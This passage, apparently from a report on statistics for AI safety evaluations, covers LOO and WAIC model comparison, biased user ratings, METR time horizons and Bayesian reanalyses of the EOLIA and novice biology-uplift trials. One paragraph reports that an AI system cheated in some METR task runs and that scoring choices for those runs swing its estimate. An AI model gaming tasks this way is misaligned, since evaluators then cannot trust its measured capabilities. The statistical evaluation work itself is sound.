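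An elpd difference smaller than 4 can still be important. Elpd is a total over all runs, so with 30 runs, a difference of 4 log units means that one statistical model gives each result a probability about 14% higher on average. Suppose the true rates on the three tasks are 20%, 40% and 60%, and an analyst knows them exactly. A model using these rates has an expected elpd lead of only 1.7 over one using a common rate of 40% after 30 runs, and the lead reaches 4 after about 70 runs.

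Smaller differences are much harder to detect. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about opinion polling, considers a group in which 40% of people support one party. Estimates of 38%, 41% and 44% differ in expected log score by at most 0.0031 per person, so reaching a total difference of 4 would take about 1,300 people. Yet according to the post, winning 38% of a group is politically very different from winning 44%. Similarly, two estimates of an AI system's success rate could fall on opposite sides of a release threshold and still predict the test results about equally well.

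*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) proposes a minimum sample size. If the better statistical model leads by an average of Δ per observation, WAIC should rank it first 95% of the time once the sample reaches about 5.41/Δ. For the three tasks, Δ is 0.058, so the formula gives 94 runs. The paper derives the formula for decision trees, using a rough approximation of the variance. The formula does not explain why averaging failed in a medical study with 40 observations, although the paper uses it to do so. It required 40.4 observations for that study, and a sample at the minimum should still give the right ranking about 95% of the time.

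### When the calculation itself breaks down

Calculating every score exactly would not remove these errors. The usual shortcuts add more errors, which are worst when samples are small and priors are weak. Suppose an AI system succeeds once in ten runs. The table gives the log score for that success under four priors.

| Prior | In-sample | WAIC | Exact LOO | Pareto *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 6) | −1.39 | −1.56 | −1.56 | 0.20 |
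| Beta(1, 1), uniform | −1.79 | −2.35 | −2.40 | 0.50 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | −2.23 | −3.56 | −4.52 | 0.91 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | −2.29 | −3.81 | −6.80 | 0.99 |

With the first two priors, WAIC almost equals exact LOO. With the weakest prior, the analyst who has seen only the nine failures gives the next run a 0.1% chance of success, but the WAIC score corresponds to 2.2%. WAIC uses the posterior variance to estimate the effect of removing the success, rather than actually removing it, which works only if removing one observation would change the posterior little. Here the success is almost the only evidence that the rate is above zero. As the prior gets weaker still, the exact LOO score falls without limit, while WAIC levels off near −3.84.

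Importance sampling, the shortcut for LOO, also struggles here, but its shape parameter *k* gives a warning. To remove a success, the method gives each posterior draw *θ* the weight 1/*θ*, so draws near zero get enormous weights. For a beta posterior, *k* has a simple exact value:

*k* = 1 / (observed successes + the prior's first parameter)

With one success and a uniform prior, *k* is 1/2. With the two weakest priors, it exceeds the limit of 0.7 that Vehtari and colleagues set. A high value means that one result largely determines the posterior, which matters to readers of a small evaluation even if no one calculates LOO.

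### One run, one task or one participant

An analyst can leave out single runs, whole tasks, or all of one participant's results. Vehtari stresses that this choice determines which kind of prediction the score assesses. He writes that in psychology, generalising from one person to another is more interesting than generalising between trials for the same person.

| What the analyst leaves out | What the score assesses |
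|---|---|
| One run of one task | Another run of a task already in the test |
| All runs of one task | A new task of the same kind |
| One participant's result on one task | Another result from someone already in the trial |
| All of one participant's results | A new person from the same population |
| The newest AI system's results | The next system, if the trend continues |

A release decision based on a human trial usually concerns people who were not in the trial, so the analyst should normally leave out whole participants. If the decision also concerns laboratory tasks outside the trial, the analyst needs to leave out whole tasks too. A trial may have hundreds of participants but only a few tasks. Predicting all of a group's results together gives only one score per group, and Sivula and colleagues expect the number of groups to determine how reliable the comparison is. With whole tasks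 left out, partial pooling scores 1.9 better than a common rate, but the standard error of 1.5 is estimated from only three scores, one for each task.

The unit left out in cross-validation does not always have to match the kind of new data the score is meant to represent. Vehtari notes that leaving out a different unit sometimes gives a more accurate estimate, with slightly more bias but much less variance. An evaluator who does this should still say what kind of new data the score is meant to represent.

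Leaving out a whole group also makes the calculation harder. *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models* (Han and Gelman, 2025) explains that the importance weight for a group is the reciprocal of a product with one factor for each observation, so the weights can become very unstable. Removing all ten runs of task A, B or C gives a *k* between 0.86 and 0.89 with uniform priors, and between 0.5 and 0.6 with the Beta(4, 6) prior. Han and Gelman propose moving from the full posterior to the reduced one through a series of intermediate distributions. With only three tasks, the evaluator can instead fit the statistical model three times, leaving out one task each time.

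### Picking the winner

An analyst rarely has only three candidates. Two choices each for the prior, the likelihood, the degree of pooling, the treatment of incomplete runs and the set of background variables make 32 statistical models. The one with the best score will usually owe some of its lead to luck. If ten equally good candidates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 log units, the best score would be too high by about 3.1 log units on average. With 100 candidates it would be too high by about 5.0, which is more than the rule of four allows for. Errors on the same data are usually correlated, which makes the real bias smaller, but the rule is meant for comparing two statistical models and doesn't correct for picking the best of many.

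According to Vehtari, the bias is small with only a few candidates. For larger searches, an analyst can repeat the whole selection inside each round of cross-validation. This *nested* cross-validation estimates the bias but does not remove it. The analyst can also use *projection*, which means fitting one rich statistical model and then looking for a simpler one that reproduces its predictions.

Vehtari first recommends avoiding selection by fitting one statistical model that includes every plausible source of variation, with carefully chosen priors. If several candidates remain, the analyst can average their predictions. Classical Bayesian averaging weights each candidate by its posterior probability, but Sheinkman and Wade warn that this tends to favour one candidate too strongly and is optimal only if the true statistical model is among the candidates. The analyst can instead use predictive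 weights, proportional to e raised to each candidate's LOO score. For the three tasks, these weights are 62% for partial pooling, 28% for the common rate and 10% for separate rates. The averaged success rate for task C is 48%.

*Stacking* instead chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best LOO score. Vehtari prefers it based on published experiments, but it can give one model 100% of the weight even when the data haven't ruled out the others. On the three tasks, it gives partial pooling 100%, although partial pooling's lead over a common rate is less than one standard error. Mixing in the other two candidates doesn't improve the score because partial pooling already predicts rates between theirs.

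For a release decision, it may be more useful to report every candidate's estimate. The estimates for task C are 60%, 50% and 40%. If all three would lead to the same safeguards, nobody needs to choose between them. Otherwise, the decision maker should know that the recommendation depends on a choice the data can't settle.

### Good predictions of the wrong quantity

A large sample and an accurate LOO score don't help if the test data don't represent what the evaluator wants to know about. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies this problem in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating, so the ratings make an AI system look worse than it is.

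The May 2026 study began with 20,000 responses that GPT-4, an older AI system, had scored for quality. Morandi and Viswanathan counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as good, which made 62.5% of the responses good. They grouped the prompts into 18 topics and kept 10,232 responses, discarding the rest because their prompts did not fit a clear topic. They hid the scores and simulated users who rated about 17% of the responses. Within a topic, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

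| Method | Estimated share of good responses | 95% credible interval | LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 26% | none | none |
| Basic hierarchical model | 36% | 33% to 40% | −134.66 |
| Same response rates in every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% | −220.91 |
| Informed hierarchical model | 55% | 38% to 72% | −133.59 |

The basic hierarchical model assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users in a topic respond equally often. The informed model lets these rates differ and puts priors on them. The models' LOO scores differ by 1.07, which is within the standard error, but their estimates differ by 18 percentage points. In 50 repetitions with new simulated users, the informed model's interval always contained the true share, and the basic model's interval never did.

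Morandi and Viswanathan write that the basic model sometimes scores better on LOO while still missing the true quality, but they give no figures for those cases. In the one comparison they publish, the informed model scores slightly better. Their stronger claim, that LOO will on average choose the wrong statistical model in such problems, goes beyond this evidence. LOO also correctly rejected the model that assumes the same response rates everywhere, by 87 log units.

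LOO can't separate the other two because both can predict the same ratings. Suppose a topic has 1,000 responses and users leave 40 positive and 60 negative ratings. We would expect these counts if 40% of the responses are good and all users leave ratings 10% of the time. We would also expect them if 80% are good, and satisfied users leave ratings 5% of the time and dissatisfied users 30%. Collecting more ratings would not help, because each topic would still provide only two counts from which to estimate three unknowns.

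The informed model relies on outside knowledge, supplied through its priors. These put the response rate of satisfied users near 7%, which is also the average rate in the simulation, and assume that dissatisfied users respond about 2.5 times as often. The model's good results therefore depend partly on how well its priors suited the simulated users. When the researchers removed the difference in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the informed model's estimate of the true share was off by 12.5 percentage points, while the basic model's was off by only 0.8.

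Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using LOO as a diagnostic and testing candidates on synthetic data with a known answer. The same advice applies to safety tests with automated graders. A measured success rate of 6.7% could come from a true rate of 6.7% and a perfect grader, or from a true rate of 2% and the imperfect grader described earlier. Evaluators can distinguish these explanations only by using human labels, however well either one predicts the grader's next score.

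### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, a widely cited measure, depends on some choices that predictive scores can inform and some that they can't. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates the chance of success to task length and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

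In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the estimates for recent systems by up to 20%. Predictive scores can help with choices about the curve, such as its shape or the prior for its slope, because every version of the curve gives a probability of success for each task. The analyst can leave out one task at a time and see which version best predicts the omitted results.

Information criteria can distinguish between curves only where there are enough tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five of its 228 tasks are that long. Suppose two curves agree on the shorter tasks, but one predicts a 50% success rate on the long ones and the other correctly predicts 70%. With one result per task, the five long tasks would give the better curve an average lead of 0.4 in total log-likelihood.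 A lead of 4 would require nearly 50 such tasks. A good overall score would therefore mostly reflect the fit to the 223 shorter tasks and would be little evidence about the part of the curve that determines the estimate.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the system had cheated. Analysts can count such runs as failures, leave them out or count them as successes, and the estimate generally rises in that order. They can't use LOO to choose between these treatments because each creates a different set of results to predict. A treatment could score better just because its results are more regular.

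The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator asking whether the system can do long tasks as instructed has good reason to count cheating as failure, while one worried about what the system might do to reach a goal may consider the cheating the most important result and want it reported separately. Evaluators also can't use predictive scores to decide whether a 50% success rate is the right standard for a dangerous task, or whether METR's tasks resemble the work that matters after release. A report that gives only one of the three time horizons should state how METR scored the cheating and how many runs it affected.

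## Bayesian reanalysis of an inconclusive trial

A trial can end without a significant result because the treatment has little effect or because the trial was too small to detect the effect, and the p-value doesn't show which. A Bayesian reanalysis of the same data estimates how probable effects of different sizes are. The results of the laboratory trial of 153 novices, described earlier, include such an analysis. In the planned analysis, slightly fewer people succeeded with AI systems than without them, but according to the Bayesian analysis, AI access probably helped. The two analyses differ mainly in which observations they use.

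### A non-significant result in medicine

A medical precedent is EOLIA, a trial of 249 patients with very severe lung failure. One group received early ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The other received conventional ventilation, with ECMO available as a rescue treatment. Within 60 days, 44 of 124 patients in the ECMO group (35%) and 57 of 125 in the other group (46%) had died. The risk ratio was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.04, p = 0.09), so the difference was not statistically significant.

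The review *Extracorporeal Life Support* objects that a difference of 11 percentage points matters to patients and that EOLIA was too small to detect it. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a fall in mortality from 60% to 40%. If ECMO lowered mortality from 46% to 36%, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about 36% of the time. According to *Extracorporeal Gas Exchange for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, the investigators stopped at 75% of planned recruitment, under a rule for ending trials that seem unlikely to succeed. In the comparison group, 28% of patients received ECMO as a rescue, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

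The p-value concerns only the hypothesis that ECMO had no effect. The EOLIA counts give a risk ratio of 0.78, and a true ratio of 0.61 would fit them about as well as a true ratio of 1. Showing that a treatment has no important effect requires an interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter, and EOLIA's interval included a 45% reduction in deaths.

### The steps of a reanalysis

A Bayesian reanalysis has five steps:

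1. State the quantity of interest, including the outcome, the people and the scale.
2. Choose priors for that quantity and justify them.
3. Combine each prior with the data to get a posterior.
4. Report the probability that the effect exceeds several stated sizes, as well as the probability that it exceeds zero.
5. Repeat the calculation with sceptical and enthusiastic priors and report all the results.

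For a risk ratio the arithmetic is short. Analysts work with its logarithm, on which doubling and halving are equally far from no effect. If the trial's estimate has a standard error of *s*, and the prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *t*, then approximately

weight on the trial = (1/*s*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

posterior mean = weight × trial estimate + (1 − weight) × prior mean

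posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018) followed these steps with the EOLIA data in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*. Their most sceptical prior was centred on no effect with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is equivalent to a trial of 264 patients that found no difference. The EOLIA counts give a log risk ratio of −0.25 with a standard error of 0.156, so EOLIA gets 48% of the weight. The posterior mean is −0.12, a risk ratio of 0.89, and the probability of any benefit is 87%. Goligher and colleagues simulated the posterior from the counts instead of using this approximation, and got a risk ratio of 0.88 and a probability of 88%.

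| Prior | Equivalent earlier evidence | Posterior risk ratio (95% credible interval) | Any benefit | Mortality lower by 10 points or more | By 20 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | None | 0.78 (0.56 to 1.04) | 96% | 53% | 2% |
| Strongly enthusiastic | 100 patients, 33% fewer deaths | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) | 99% | 65% | 2% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, 22% fewer deaths | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96) | 99% | 51% | 0% |
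| Sceptical | 100 patients, no difference | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.07) | 93% | 30% | 0% |
| Strongly sceptical | 264 patients, no difference | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 88% | 13% | 0% |
| Based on earlier studies | Three real studies at full weight | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.94) | 99% | 79% | 4% |

Under every prior, the probability of some benefit is high and the probability of a 20-point benefit, which the trial was designed to detect, is close to zero. The probability of a benefit of at least 10 points ranges from 13% to 79%, depending on the prior. Goligher and colleagues suggested that even a two-point benefit might be worthwhile, because it would save about 500 lives a year in the United States, but they left the choice of threshold to the reader.

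*Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, a health technology assessment, criticises the reanalysis as unplanned. It warns that repeated analyses of the same data increase the risk of a false finding and that flexible priors could explain the apparent benefit. The objection about priors is weak, because the probability of benefit is 96% with the nearly flat prior and still 88% with the strongly sceptical one. The objection about planning is stronger. Goligher and colleagues kept the trial's original hypothesis and outcome, which limited their freedom to choose a favourable analysis. But they chose their priors after EOLIA's results were public, and they acknowledge that it was then too late to collect expert opinions uninfluenced by those results.

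Later reanalyses show why reporting one probability is not enough. *Extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation versus standard treatment for refractory out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* describes a reanalysis of INCEPTION, a trial of extracorporeal resuscitation. With a minimally informative prior, the probability of any benefit was 71.6%, but the probability of a clinically important benefit (more than five percentage points) was 42.1%. A prior centred on no effect already gives a 50% probability of benefit before any patient enrols, so 71.6% is a modest increase. The investigators in ARREST, another trial of the same treatment, used Bayesian methods from the start and required a probability above 98.6% to declare the treatment superior at an interim analysis.

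### The trial of 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI systems and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks. The primary outcome was success on all three core tasks (tasks 2 to 4). The main analysis kept all 153 participants in their assigned groups, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions.

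The researchers registered the trial in advance and finalised the analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI. Before that point, they replaced a test based on the normal distribution with Fisher's exact test because successes were rare. They also lowered the success threshold for Task 4 to a fifth of its original value to allow for limits in the materials they had supplied.

| Outcome | Successes with AI (of 77) | Without AI (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided P |
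|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Task 1, preliminary | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Task 2, core | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Task 3, core | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Task 4, core | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Task 5, additional | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The p-values are one-sided because the researchers tested only whether AI access helped. The p-value for the primary outcome is above 0.5 because the AI group did slightly worse.

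Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, Task 2 showed a significant difference, with 51 successes in 64 against 40 in 64 (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task measures a separate skill. That is reasonable for a reader who cares about Task 2 in particular, but for one who picks it out because it was significant, the appropriate P value is 0.10, after multiplying by four for the number of secondary outcomes. Excluding people who dropped out also weakens the protection of randomisation, because AI access may have affected who stayed.

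The trial was small for the effect it was meant to detect. Based on pilot simulations, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Because the internet group had only five successes, the AI group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times the internet group's success rate, for a significant result.

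Hong and colleagues recalculated the power using the observed success rate in the internet group. They report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The one-sided Fisher test they actually used is more conservative, with power of only about 24% and 59% at the same rates. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about four times in ten.

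The trial was more informative about the absolute difference in success rates than about their ratio. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The METR post on the trial gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The 2025 results rule out an average uplift of that size for these novices and tasks, but not a doubling of a low success rate.

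### Nine successes and three priors

A Bayesian analysis of the primary outcome alone needs only the number of successes and failures in each group. With uniform priors for the two success rates, the posterior is Beta(5, 74) for the AI group and Beta(6, 72) for the internet group. The probability that the AI group's true rate is higher is about 37%, and the probability that it is more than twice as high is about 7%.

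Comparing results under an enthusiastic and a sceptical prior on the ratio shows how much the conclusion depends on prior opinion. The enthusiastic prior can come from forecasts made before the results were known, which Goligher and colleagues did not have for EOLIA. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecasts were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a ratio of 2.25. The medians don't show how certain the forecasters were about the ratio, so the calculation below follows Goligher and colleagues' rule for enthusiastic priors and assumes a 5% chance that AI access lowers the success rate. The sceptical prior is centred on no effect, with a 5% chance that access at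 least doubles the rate.

| Prior for the risk ratio | Posterior risk ratio (95% credible interval) | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 0.79 (0.22 to 2.83) | 36% | 8% | 3% |
| Sceptical | 0.93 (0.47 to 1.87) | 42% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Based on the forecasts | 1.54 (0.71 to 3.32) | 86% | 25% | 9% |

These figures use the normal approximation, which is rough for nine successes but comes close to the exact 37% with uniform priors. Replacing the nearly flat prior with an enthusiast's prior more than doubles the probability that AI access helped. In EOLIA, the choice of prior moved the probability of benefit only between 88% and 99%. EOLIA was less sensitive to the prior because it had more events, with 101 deaths and a standard error of 0.156 for the log risk ratio, while the novice trial had nine successes and a standard error of 0.65. The forecast-based prior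 carries 1.7 times as much information as the novice trial's data, and the sceptical prior 2.4 times as much.

In medicine, a sceptical prior is cautious because it guards against adopting a treatment that doesn't work. In a safety evaluation, a prior that expects little uplift makes an AI system look less dangerous, so an evaluator who reports only the sceptical analysis has not given the reader the cautious case.

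The forecast-based prior may not be reliable either. The forecasters predicted a 27% success rate for the AI group, which was far too high, since four successes in 77 give an exact 95% interval from 1.4% to 12.8%. Such a large error in the rate is a reason to doubt their forecast of the ratio as well.

### How the other tasks change the result

Hong and colleagues used more of the data in their own Bayesian analysis, which they decided on after the planned analyses had produced too few successes. They fitted four statistical models to the results on all five tasks. Two were task-level models that treated participants as interchangeable, and the other two gave each participant a level of skill. In each pair, one model estimated the five tasks independently and the other partially pooled them.

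The researchers chose the participant-level model with partial pooling, based on its LOO score. They used it to simulate results for each participant and task and then compared the groups. For the core sequence, the estimated risk ratio was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that AI access helped.

The change from 37% to 77.8% comes mainly from the results on single tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five, including two of the three core tasks. If success on one core task were unrelated to success on another, the single-task rates would imply 1.5 people completing all three in the AI group and 0.9 in the internet group, a risk ratio of 1.62. The actual numbers were higher, at four in the AI group and five in the internet group, because the same people tended to succeed repeatedly and because participants could attempt Task 4 only after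 succeeding at Task 2. Nine people are too few to outweigh hundreds of single-task results, so the statistical model treats most of the AI group's deficit on the full sequence as chance.

There is a good case for using the extra data. The core sequence consists of the single tasks, so someone who completes Task 2 more often with AI is better placed to complete the sequence. Comparing only four people with five would ignore 765 recorded results and waste most of the trial.

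But the extra data also require more assumptions. Randomisation supports the comparison on the primary outcome without assumptions about how the tasks relate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly estimate the causal effect for each task, because participants chose what to work on and when, some tasks opened later than others, and Task 4 had a prerequisite. None of their four statistical models, as described, represents the prerequisite directly.

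Task 3 is a particular concern because it was the only task on which the AI group did worse, and Hong and colleagues report that the AI systems often recommended the wrong materials for it. An effect near zero or below is therefore plausible, but partial pooling pulls the estimate towards the more favourable results on the other four tasks. Few people in either group completed Task 3, so it limits how many can complete the whole sequence. If AI access didn't help there, the pooled estimate for the sequence is probably too high.

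Even taken at face value, a 77.8% probability that AI access helped is not strong evidence. It corresponds to odds of 3.5 to 1, up from even odds before the trial if the priors were centred on no effect, as weakly informative priors usually are.

### What the LOO table supports

| Statistical model | LOO score (standard error) | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Participant-level, pooled tasks | −309.0 (15.6) | 94.4 |
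| Participant-level, independent tasks | −310.8 (15.9) | 97.9 |
| Task-level, pooled tasks | −362.7 (15.9) | 7.2 |
| Task-level, independent tasks | −364.9 (16.3) | 10.0 |

The scores cover the same 765 results, five for each participant. A hand calculation confirms this for the last row. Fitting ten separate success rates, one for each task in each group, gives a maximised log likelihood of −354.8, and subtracting 1 per parameter gives −364.8.

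The participant-level models lead by about 54 log units. The table gives no paired standard errors for the differences, but a lead this large strongly supports including participant effects. Including them also represents the uncertainty in the uplift estimate more accurately, because one person's five results are not independent.

Part of the lead reflects attendance more than laboratory skill. Of the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, only four succeeded at Task 2, compared with 91 of the other 128. A model with participant effects can use someone's failures on other tasks as evidence that they were absent. Among the 128 regular attenders, the lead shrinks to about 36 log units, which is still large.

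Partial pooling leads by only 1.8 log units at the participant level and 2.2 at the task level, both below the threshold of 4 that Vehtari gives for a difference worth interpreting, so the scores don't settle whether to pool the tasks. The odds ratios for AI access on the five tasks differ by no more than chance would typically produce, so a model that assumes five independent effects and one that assumes five similar effects predict almost equally well. Hong and colleagues report that all four statistical models gave broadly consistent pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. The choice of partial pooling therefore matters less for the average effect than for the effect on a single task such as Task 3.

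LOO also can't show from this table whether AI access had any effect, because all four statistical models include an AI effect. The published task-level results allow a rough check. A statistical model with one success rate per task and no AI effect has a maximised log likelihood of −357.6 and five parameters, so its approximate predictive score is −362.6, almost the same as the −362.7 for pooled tasks with an AI effect. Predictive performance alone therefore barely distinguishes a modest uplift from none in this trial.

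The analysts left out one participant's result on one task at a time, so the scores apply to people already in the trial. Participant effects would help much less for a new novice, whose skill is unknown.

### Does the trial exclude a 2.6-fold effect?

Hong and colleagues also used the chosen statistical model to predict the effect on a hypothetical new task of the same general kind. The estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI access would help. They conclude that the average uplift per task is probably modest and that the results likely exclude effects above about 2.6-fold. (The confidence interval for the primary outcome also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence.)

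The claim has some independent support for the average novice on the core sequence. With a nearly flat prior, the primary counts alone leave about a 3% chance that the true ratio is above 2.6. With the forecast-based prior, that chance is 9%, so "likely" is fair for someone who began with high expectations, but "excluded" would be too strong.

The evidence is weaker for a new task because the prediction generalises from only five tasks. The width of the prediction interval depends on how much the effect of AI access varies between tasks, and the data provide little information about that. We can simplify the calculation by assuming that log odds ratios are normally distributed across tasks and that 10% of people can complete the new task without AI.

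| Standard deviation between tasks | 95% interval for the risk ratio on a new task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 to 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 to 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 to 3.2 |

The five observed effects favour a standard deviation of 0 over one of 0.5 by a factor of only about 2.7, so the upper limit of 2.6 depends heavily on the prior for the standard deviation. This calculation ignores that the same people attempted every task, so it can't replace the published analysis. Readers would need to see how the limit changes under other priors, as in the table for EOLIA. The published comparison of four statistical models doesn't show this, because it tests different model structures.

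Another difficulty is that the largest possible risk ratio depends on how often participants succeed without AI. On Task 1, 78% did, so even perfect success with AI would have given a risk ratio of only 1.29. The maximum on Task 2 was 1.81, so neither task could have shown a 2.6-fold effect, however useful the AI systems were. An odds ratio of 3 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.18 on Task 1 and 2.65 on Task 5. An average over easy and hard tasks therefore gives little information about the largest ratio possible on a hard task, and dangerous tasks are likely to be hard.

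The post-hoc choice of analysis is less of a concern here because Hong and colleagues published their code, described the analysis as post-hoc and reported all four statistical models. Still, they chose to pool the tasks after seeing that the planned analysis was uninformative, and pooling made the result more precise and more favourable to AI. A repeat trial could specify the same statistical model and priors in advance.

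The largest gap is between the average effect and the worst case, because a risk ratio for a typical novice doesn't limit what an unusually capable or determined user could achieve. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, or of what novices could do with better tools built around the AI systems. Results also differ for other kinds of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI access significantly improved novices' results on computer-based tasks, so even an accurate average for these five laboratory tasks would not apply to biology in general.

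Hong and colleagues checked whether some participants benefited more than others, but only on Task 2, because the other tasks had too few successes. They write that participants who used the AI systems more did not perform better. The odds ratio was 1.39 per standard deviation increase in use, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. That interval includes a substantial advantage for heavy users, so this is another non-significant result that doesn't rule out an effect.

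### How the result reached the public

Active Site, which ran the trial, reports completion rates of 5% with AI and 7% without in its public summary. It then gives a best estimate that the uplift for the average novice lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the pooled statistical model. The two percentages alone give a wider interval of 0.24 to 2.62. A reader who takes the narrower range as the uncertainty around 5% and 7% will think that the trial measured the primary outcome more precisely than it did. Active Site does warn in the summary that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

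Active Site also notes that the AI group was ahead at 16 of the 17 steps in the core tasks. Hong and colleagues count 21 of 22 steps when they include Task 5. The steps are not independent evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, and an early lead tends to persist. Hong and colleagues' Bayesian analysis of progress avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each participant reached on a task. For each of the four tasks, it gives a probability between 81% and 96% that AI access helped people get further. This is better evidence of some benefit than the primary outcome, though it concerns progress rather than completion.

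The forecasters changed their estimates modestly in response to the results. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 caused by people, whether by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% for a hypothetical future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

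Repeating the trial at the same size would probably leave the ratio almost as uncertain. Researchers would need about 2,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the pooled estimate of 1.32 on the primary outcome, assuming the same success rate in the internet group and a one-sided 5% test. Detecting a doubling of the ratio would take about 250 per group. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies and longer trials, so that more people have a chance to finish, and recommend measuring progress step by step. Either change would help more than reanalysing the same nine successes again.

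## From the test to the conditions of release

A larger repeat of the novice trial would still test volunteers on set tasks with one year's AI systems. Cross-validation has the same limit, because it scores a statistical model on held-out results from the same dataset. After release, other people use the system for other tasks, with newer tools, and far more often than any evaluator did. A test can miss a failure because later uses differ from the test or because there are many more of them, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate problems in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

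### The average effect and the next study

Suppose that several teams run trials of an AI system's effect on people's work, each with its own participants and tasks. A common statistical model for their results is

*y*ₖ = *μ* + *u*ₖ + *e*ₖ

Here *y*ₖ is the result of study *k*, usually the logarithm of a ratio, and *μ* is the average effect over all such studies. The true effect in study *k* differs from *μ* by *u*ₖ because of the study's particular people, tasks and tools. The sampling error is *e*ₖ, and *τ*, the standard deviation of the *u* terms, measures how much the true effects vary between studies.

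If *m* is the estimate of *μ* and SE its standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect is

*m* ± 1.96 × SE

and the 95% *prediction interval* for the true effect in the next study is

*m* ± 1.96 × √( SE² + *τ*² )

More studies shrink SE towards zero but leave *τ* as it is. Suppose 20 trials, each with a standard error of 0.1 on the log scale, find an average uplift of 20%, and *τ* is 0.2. The confidence interval for the average uplift runs from 9% to 32%. The prediction interval runs from a 20% loss to an 80% gain, which is the relevant range for someone about to release the system in a new setting. Both intervals should be wider if the analyst has to estimate *τ* from a few studies. The same reasoning applies to tasks within one study, which is why the novice trial's prediction for a new task depended so much on the assumed spread between tasks.

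### A single trial of software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made experienced open-source developers faster. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). On the log scale, the estimate is 0.174 with a standard error of 0.079. If sampling error were the only uncertainty, the probability of a slowdown would be about 99%, but only for those developers, tasks and tools.

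In 2026 an analyst unconnected with METR estimated what the trial implied about other studies. A single trial doesn't provide the value of *τ* this requires, so the analyst took it from collections of randomised trials in medicine and economics, where *τ* is typically about 0.22 and 0.31 on the log scale. Some versions of the estimate also used the usual size of average effects in those fields, which pulls *μ* towards zero. The table converts the published log values to percentages, and a positive figure means tasks take longer with AI.

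| Source of the priors | Probability of an average slowdown | Average effect (95% interval) | Effect in a new study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad prior, no borrowing | 66% | −66% to +247% | −87% to +863% |
| Economics, variation only | 72% | −56% to +193% | −71% to +351% |
| Economics, variation and size | 72% | −34% to +82% | −58% to +181% |
| Medicine, variation only | 79% | −37% to +132% | −58% to +230% |
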